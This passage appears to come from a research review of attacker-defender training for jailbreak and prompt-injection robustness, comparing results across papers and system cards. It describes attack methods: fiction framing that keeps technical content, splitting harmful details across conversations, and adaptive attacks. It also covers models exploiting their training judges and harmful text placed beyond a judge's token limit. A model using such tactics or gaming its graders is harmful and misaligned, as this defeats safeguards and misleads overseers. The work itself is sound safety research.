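*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI system that trains an attacker against a varied group of defenders. The attacker started as GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model. It can try an attack on a defender and revise it based on the response before submitting it.

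In the jailbreak exercises, the attacker tries to steer a plausible conversation towards prohibited help, over one or more messages. A rubric scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker tries to raise this score, and the defender tries to lower it by safely completing the request or refusing, whichever is appropriate. Filters reject implausible conversations and attacks that already contain the harmful content and only ask the defender to translate or reword it.

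Unlike r = h · s, the harm score gives the defender no extra credit for a useful safe answer, so other parts of the training would have to prevent refusal collapse.

The exercises on prompt injection do include such pressure. A prompt injection is an instruction that conflicts with what the developer or user wants, often hidden in something the model reads, such as a web page or email. In these exercises, the defender must ignore the malicious instruction and complete the original task, so it would fail if it stopped working.

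OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's prompt injections and on many ordinary tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, while GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2%. In a recreation of a public contest on indirect prompt injection, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time. On harder sets of attacks and scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89%.

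These results don't settle whether safe completion stops jailbreaks. The reported robustness scores cover only prompt injection, and Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks. They say they evaluated false refusals but give no rates, so we can't tell whether the added robustness made GPT-5.6 less useful.

The conflict may also be easier to resolve in prompt injection, because the model can usually ignore the attacker and still do everything the user asked. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so the model must decide which parts of their request to satisfy.

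### What successive releases show

Newer models have sometimes improved in both safety and helpfulness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and was more helpful on legitimate ones. It was less likely to refuse harmless requests or add needless warnings. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the previous model.

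Astra also did better against attackers that adapted over several messages and had not contributed to its training. The model passes that test only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attacks. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that fewer false refusals always mean more successful jailbreaks. But OpenAI had also introduced new robustness training, which may have offset any harm from making the model more helpful.

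OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more readily when a user has been flagged as potentially high risk. This should cause fewer refusals for harmless users than applying the stricter threshold to everyone.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's statement that, in the next release, it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after jailbreak resistance got worse. SecureBio, an outside tester, found a related problem before release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra that rarely refused requests in a biological benchmark about evading screening. OpenAI had switched off the separate classifiers that normally screen for biological risks. After SecureBio reported the result, OpenAI provided an updated version that refused every request. Versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

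Refusing every harmful request meets the benchmark's standard, but it doesn't show whether the updated model also refused more harmless biology questions. These accounts also don't explain what caused the regression, so the regression isn't evidence that helpfulness pressure weakened the model.

Anthropic's results are similarly mixed:

- For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 in cybersecurity tests of Claude Code, its coding agent. It also refused more harmless ones. Misuse robustness improved overall, but there were small regressions in resistance to harmful system prompts and to prefilling.
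- For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reports very low rates of false refusal in general areas covered by its usage policy and says that its cybersecurity safeguards were extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break.
- For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports fewer false alarms from its classifiers than Fable 5 had at launch and no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. It still chose a wide safety margin because the model had stronger cybersecurity skills, and it expected the classifiers to block some harmless requests.

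The Fable results partly concern separate classifiers, so they don't show how the underlying model would behave on its own. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on Astra without the production safeguards. Comparing the two companies' figures would therefore mix up different layers of protection.

Even comparisons between one company's models can mislead, because developers may change the model's size, training data, reasoning, safety policy and grading at once. OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not directly comparable. Its fixed jailbreak set also favours new models, because attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat older ones. OpenAI used an attacker it had kept out of the training data to write half the prompts. This tests whether Astra's training generalises beyond the attacks it had seen, but the older models are still at a disadvantage.

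In Yuan and colleagues' biological tests, GPT-5 Thinking was much safer than o3, but the controlled pair were equally safe. If we had only the comparison between released models, we might credit safe-completion training with the whole improvement. The researchers suggest that stronger models may learn safe completion more effectively, but GPT-5's other changes could also explain the difference.

Independent tests can at least apply the same standard to every model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. It combines four public evaluations with a new test of common jailbreak techniques. Using one index avoids changing the test between releases, but it can't show which change in training made a model better or worse.

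### Can partial help leak harmful information?

The main objection to safe completion is that a partial answer may give an attacker something useful, while a flat refusal gives away almost nothing. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that emphasising helpfulness can lead a model to reveal unsafe details, especially on dual-use prompts.

In one example from GPT-Red's training, an attacker presented a dangerous request as material for fiction. It told the defender to replace anything unsafe with a harmless fictional equivalent, but to keep as much of the technical teaching as possible. Safe completion encourages a similar compromise. The defender's answer contained harmful text, which Wallace and colleagues withheld. The attack succeeded because only the answer's framing was safe, so a judge must assess the technical details as well as whether the model claims to have changed them.

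Answers could also be safe individually but dangerous together. Suppose a harmful procedure needs ten details and the policy allows two per answer. An attacker could ask for a different pair in each of five conversations and obtain all ten. Every answer could receive s = 1, and the helpfulness score would reward the model for supplying both details each time.

Refusal training doesn't reliably prevent this either. If each question looks innocent, a refusal-trained model may answer all five in full. It may also give all ten details to one well-disguised request, as o3 did with the ignition figures. Safe completion does better if it makes the attacker do more work or withholds the details that matter most, but worse if the refusal-trained model would have recognised the questions as suspicious and refused them all.

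Yuan and colleagues found that unsafe answers became less severe, but they graded each answer separately, so their result applies to leaks within a single answer and doesn't measure what an attacker could assemble from several. OpenAI's test of attacks over several messages comes closer, but it checks whether the model gives unsafe help during an attack, so several attempts could each pass and still reveal enough together to cause harm. A direct test would give an attacker a fixed number of questions, combine the answers, and compare how useful the result was with what the same attacker could get from a refusal-trained model.

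One response is to track risk across conversations. OpenAI tested Astra with a system for this on difficult cases involving self-harm and violence, where no single message may reveal the danger. Such tracking could also help detect someone collecting technical details piece by piece, although an attacker who spread the questions across unconnected accounts would be harder to catch.

Another approach is to make refusals more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) uses steering to add explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests the model refuses. If the alternatives are safe, this should reveal less harmful information than partly answering a dangerous request. But a user whose harmless request is wrongly refused still won't get the answer.

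## How far can these measurements be trusted?

The measurements are good enough to show that attacker-defender training makes models harder to jailbreak. They are much less reliable for ranking the methods or estimating how much robustness a model loses when developers restore its helpfulness.

### One model, three sets of scores

Three papers tested Self-RedTeam's version of Qwen2.5-7B. To score the answers, Liu and colleagues mainly used WildGuard, Paulus and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Wen and colleagues used Qwen3Guard. Each cell below gives the score before and after Self-RedTeam training.

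| Measure | Self-RedTeam's paper (WildGuard) | AdvGame's paper (GPT-4o) | MAGIC's paper (Qwen3Guard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe XSTest prompts answered | 94.8% → 96.0% | 82.4% → 82.8% | 94.0% → 90.4% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | 99.2% → 97.9% | 100.0% → 98.4% | 99.2% → 98.0% |
| WildJailbreak attack success | 86.4% → 48.9% | 69.6% → 41.1% | 70.1% → 44.2% |
| HarmBench ready-made attack success | 27.8% → 16.1% | 31.6% → 16.8% | 36.3% → 23.7% |
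| DAN attack success | 39.0% → 22.2% | 36.3% → 36.3% | 32.7% → 32.3% |

On XSTest, the model trained with Self-RedTeam answered three more of the 250 prompts than the original model in the first paper, one more in the second and nine fewer in the third. Chance could plausibly explain all three changes, even though the first suggests slightly fewer false refusals and the third suggests more. The original model's scores differ by about 30 prompts across the papers, although the model and prompts were the same. That gap is too large to be chance, and most of it must come from how the researchers generated or judged the answers.

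The starting attack success rates also differ across the three papers, but Self-RedTeam cut them by similar proportions. The reductions were 43%, 41% and 37% on WildJailbreak, and 42%, 47% and 35% on HarmBench. The proportional change within a paper therefore seems more trustworthy than the rate itself.

DAN, the test set closest to pure competing-objective attacks, is the exception. Liu and colleagues found a large improvement on it, while the other two papers found almost none. If those two are right, the 7B model gained almost no robustness to DAN for the conversational loss to remove, and the 49% share calculated earlier means little. The difference could come from the judge. It could also come from the model, since Liu and colleagues averaged three training runs and the other teams tested the publicly released version.

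Results also change when another team repeats the training. Paulus and colleagues used the public code to train a Llama 3.1 8B version of Self-RedTeam. Their model answered 72.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, compared with 93.6% in Liu and colleagues' paper. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 29.9% to 13.1%, while the score of Liu and colleagues' model fell only from 24.7% to 21.4%. The larger drop resembles that of Self-RedTeam without the conversational loss, so the two teams may not have trained the same version.

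Even the most extreme case of refusal collapse looks milder in a second study. Liu and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answered only 0.4% of XSTest's safe prompts after latent adversarial training. Paulus and colleagues tested a released model trained with the same method but built on the slightly older Llama 3 8B, and it answered 62.0%.

### Borrowed scores

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested AdvGRPO and the original Qwen2.5-7B themselves, but they copied the scores for AdvGame and Self-RedTeam from Paulus and colleagues. The two teams' scores for the original model show how different their tests were:

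| Original Qwen2.5-7B | AdvGRPO's paper | AdvGame's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Safe XSTest prompts answered | 95.6% | 82.4% |
| WildJailbreak attack success | 85.9% | 69.6% |
| HarmBench attack success | 18.8% | 31.6% |
| DAN attack success | 39.3% | 36.3% |

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that AdvGRPO's defenders comply with more XSTest prompts than AdvGame's, but that gap existed before either team trained its defender. AdvGRPO's defender trained against the larger attacker answered 93.6% of the prompts, down 2.0 points from its starting score, and AdvGame's answered 81.2%, down 1.2 points. The gap therefore narrowed slightly during training, from 13.2 points to 12.4.

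The attack success rates are also hard to compare because the two teams used different tests. A rough correction is to assume that switching from one team's test to the other's moves every model by the same distance on the bell curve used earlier. On WildJailbreak, AdvGame's 8.5% would then become about 21% in AdvGRPO's test, roughly tying AdvGRPO's 21.2%. On HarmBench, where both defenders scored 4.7%, AdvGame's rate would fall to about 2%, putting it ahead. AdvGame's lead on DAN (10.3% versus 24.0%) is more credible because the original model scored about the same in both teams' tests.

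Wen and colleagues copied Self-RedTeam's scores for Llama, but this caused less distortion. They used WildGuard for their own Llama tests to match the earlier paper, and their attack success rates for the original model were within about seven points of Liu and colleagues'.

### Attacks aimed at the trained model

HarmBench's ready-made attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time against AdvGame's Qwen defender. When Paulus and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on the same defender, PAIR succeeded 7.2% of the time, TAP 10.0% and GCG 25.3%.

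GCG's result may overstate the danger from ordinary users, because the attack needs access to the model's internals and often produces unreadable strings. Paulus and colleagues trained only against readable attacks and suggest filtering out improbable text separately.

These are the adaptive results for Qwen2.5-7B from the three papers that report them:

| Paper | Model | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AutoDAN |
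|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Original | 30.5% | – | – | 55.5% |
| Self-RedTeam | Self-RedTeam | 18.5% | – | – | 33.6% |
| AdvGame | Original | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | – |
| AdvGame | Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | – |
| AdvGame | AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | – |
| MAGIC | Original | 44.4% | 63.8% | 43.9% | 47.8% |
| MAGIC | Self-RedTeam | 31.9% | 40.0% | 22.5% | 30.3% |
| MAGIC | MAGIC | 25.3% | 35.6% | 11.3% | 24.4% |

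All three defences helped against every attack, but they left models more vulnerable than the fixed tests suggest. HarmBench's ready-made attacks succeeded against MAGIC 5.5% of the time, a lower rate than for any adaptive attack. AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds up a library of attack strategies, still succeeded against MAGIC 54.7% of the time, down from 75.0% for the original model. The relative gap was larger for MAGIC's 14B defender, against which DAN's fixed prompts succeeded 0.3% of the time and AutoDAN-Turbo's attacks 30.3%.

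However, papers can test the same attack in different ways. PAIR succeeded against Self-RedTeam 18.5%, 37.2% or 31.9% of the time, depending on the paper. The judges and attack settings differed. Wen and colleagues limited PAIR to three rounds and GCG to 50 search steps, while Paulus and colleagues used the default settings in HarmBench's code.

We can compare AdvGame and MAGIC only through Self-RedTeam, which appears in both papers. On PAIR, AdvGame beat Self-RedTeam by 30 points, and MAGIC beat it by less than 7. On GCG, attacks succeeded half as often against MAGIC as against Self-RedTeam, while AdvGame did slightly worse than it. AdvGame therefore looks stronger against readable attacks and MAGIC against search-based ones, but testing both on the same setup could overturn either conclusion.

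Attacks spread over several messages were harder to stop. Wen and colleagues gave an attack called X-Teaming ten strategies for each of 158 harmful behaviours. At least one strategy worked for 94.9% of behaviours against the original 7B model, 89.9% against Self-RedTeam and 85.4% against MAGIC. Across all 1,580 attempts, the success rates were 50.7%, 50.4% and 43.0% respectively, so Self-RedTeam gave almost no protection by this measure. Liu and colleagues' own X-Teaming test showed a fall from 88% to 80%, but this was a difference of only four behaviours out of 50.

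Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their defenders only on fixed sets, although they had trained an attacker that could have provided a demanding adaptive test. The attacker's multi-message version succeeded on 91.0% of HarmBench's standard behaviours against GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. Testing it on other teams' defenders would be more informative than testing it on AdvGRPO's, because a defender may have learned the patterns of the attacker it was trained against. For example, MAGIC's attacker succeeded 58.0% of the time against the original Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 37.3% for an untrained attacker. Against MAGIC's own defender, it succeeded 9.0% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the untrained attacker.

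Adaptive tests also need a check for false refusals. One Llama version of AdvGame, trained with individual scores instead of pairwise comparisons, kept the success rates of PAIR, TAP and GCG attacks below 10%, but it answered only 45.6% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts.

### Why restored models need adaptive tests

Restoring helpfulness may open a small gap that a fixed test misses and an attacker finds. Suppose a model refuses any prompt it rates above 0.10 for harm, and no rewrite of a certain harmful request gets below that. The developer raises the threshold to 0.25 to reduce false refusals, and 1% of rewrites now get through. If every request in a fixed test behaved this way, and the test used one rewrite of each, attack success would rise by one point, which would be hard to tell from noise. An attacker who tried 100 rewrites at random would succeed

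1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

of the time. One who learned from the model's replies would probably need fewer attempts. (The figures are illustrative.)

Fixed prompts are also likely to miss a model's weakest points. After training on harmless prompts that look harmful, a model may become most vulnerable to harmful prompts that resemble those examples. A test set written before that training would include such prompts only by luck, but an adaptive attacker can search for them.

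The adaptive tests of these systems omit the most useful comparison, which is between versions with and without the training that restores helpfulness. Liu and colleagues attacked the original models and the versions trained with the conversational loss, but not the versions trained without it. Wen and colleagues attacked full MAGIC but not the more cautious MAGIC-base. We therefore know roughly how much restoring helpfulness weakened the defenses on fixed prompts, but the effect could be larger against an attacker who adapts. In the steering experiments, researchers ran adaptive attacks before and after steering, and the attacks succeeded more often afterward.

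### Pooled scores hide the type of attack

A rise in attack success may not come from competing objectives, because the main test sets mix different kinds of attack. The ready-made HarmBench set has 100 prompts from each of its 15 methods, including human-written jailbreaks, persuasive rewrites, strings found by automated search, and requests with no attack added.

An average over many attack methods can hide a large change in one of them. The conversational loss raised the 14B model's attack success on this set from 4.6% to 6.4%, or 27 more prompts out of 1,500. If the increase was spread evenly, it amounts to fewer than two prompts per method. If it all came from one method, that method's success rate rose by 27 points. The pooled figure can't distinguish these cases, but a breakdown by method could, and it would need no new training.

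WildJailbreak is harder to break down because each prompt mixes several tactics. Attacks invented during training also mix tactics. In one of MAGIC's examples, the attacker turned a request for a conspiracy theory into a role play, softened its wording and translated it into French. The role play creates competing objectives, and the translation may exploit mismatched generalization.

A cleaner test would present the same harmful requests in two forms, to a model before and after its helpfulness is restored. The first form would add an instruction that conflicts with refusal, such as a required opening for the reply, with a neutral instruction as the control. The second would use an encoding or a language that safety training rarely covers, with no conflicting instruction. If helpfulness pressure specifically revives competing-objective jailbreaks, the success rate should rise more for the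 first form than for the second.

Wei and colleagues used controls of this kind in their original experiments, but on models that had not gone through attacker-defender training. The data that MAGIC's attacker was trained on could supply some of the material, since it includes labels for 20 rewriting styles, including role play, four encodings and five translations.

### Judges shared between training and testing

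A model trained to satisfy a judge may learn to produce harmful answers that the judge misses. If the same judge scores the final test, the model will look safer than it is. Self-RedTeam used WildGuard for training and for much of its testing, and MAGIC used Qwen3Guard for both. AdvGame and AdvGRPO used different judges for training and testing.

MAGIC's results give some reason for concern. Wen and colleagues scored answers to HarmBench's 320 plain requests with Qwen3Guard in one test and GPT-4o in another:

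| Qwen2.5-7B version | Attack success, Qwen3Guard | Attack success, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 25.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 4.7% | 19.4% |
| MAGIC | 1.9% | 13.4% |

The judges agreed about the original model but not about the trained ones. MAGIC eliminated 92% of successful attacks according to Qwen3Guard, but 48% according to GPT-4o. Wen and colleagues attribute such differences to GPT-4o's finer and more rigorous scoring.

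Overfitting to the training judge would produce this pattern for MAGIC, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Self-RedTeam used WildGuard in training and shows a similar gap. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard may miss the same harmful answers, or the answers in the two tests may have been generated under different settings.

Liu and colleagues argue that their gains are not specific to WildGuard. Their best evidence is that a model trained with Qwen3Guard also improved when WildGuard scored it. Scores from separate judges also improved under adaptive attacks. They add that some benchmarks, including DAN, use predefined labels instead of a guard model's verdict. That argument is weaker because a label can show that a prompt is harmful, but the model's answer still has to be judged.

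Paulus and colleagues found that a training judge's rewards can be misleading. When they replaced pairwise comparisons with individual scores, the rewards on held-out prompts looked better, but the defender was much easier to jailbreak, as judged by GPT-4o. A smaller training judge also gave higher rewards, which they took as a possible sign that the model was exploiting the judge.

Liu et al. and Wen et al. passed only the first 512 tokens of each answer to the judge, so even a good judge could rate an answer safe if the harmful content came after a long harmless introduction.

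### Too few runs, and mostly small models

Most of the comparisons use one training run per version. The 5.4-point standard deviation on WildJailbreak from AdvGRPO's ablation is based on only three runs, so it is a rough estimate of how much results vary between runs. If results follow a bell curve, its 95% confidence interval is about 3 to 34 points.

If 5.4 is accurate, a researcher would need about six runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, and about 20 of each to detect a 5-point difference. Even the larger number is feasible at this scale. Liu and colleagues' experiments took two to four hours each on four GPUs, so the 40 runs needed to compare two versions would occupy one such machine for at most a week.

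The defenders in these four systems were Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models from 2024, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models may be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which would leave less conflict between helpfulness and safety. Using small attackers could also make this conflict look worse than it is. Paulus and colleagues think AdvGame's Llama defender refused so many harmless requests that looked harmful because its attacker was too weak to disguise harmless requests well. They suggest adding ready-made requests of this kind to the training data, but didn't do so themselves because they wanted to isolate the effect of the game.

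### Answering is not the same as helping

"Helpfulness" covers at least two measurements here. XSTest and WildJailbreak's harmless prompts test whether a model refuses, while AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test whether it writes good answers. One can change without the other. For example, self-play without the conversational loss made Qwen2.5-14B's answers worse without making it refuse more XSTest prompts.

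The distinction between refusing a request and failing to help with it matters especially for AdvGame, whose defenders learn to deflect harmful requests instead of refusing them. A defender that misclassifies a harmless request as harmful may reply with engaging generalities, and a test that checks only for refusals could count that reply as compliance.

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard would probably miss this failure too, since their prompts are ordinary requests that the defender is unlikely to mistake for attacks. To find it, researchers would have to grade the quality of answers to harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks.
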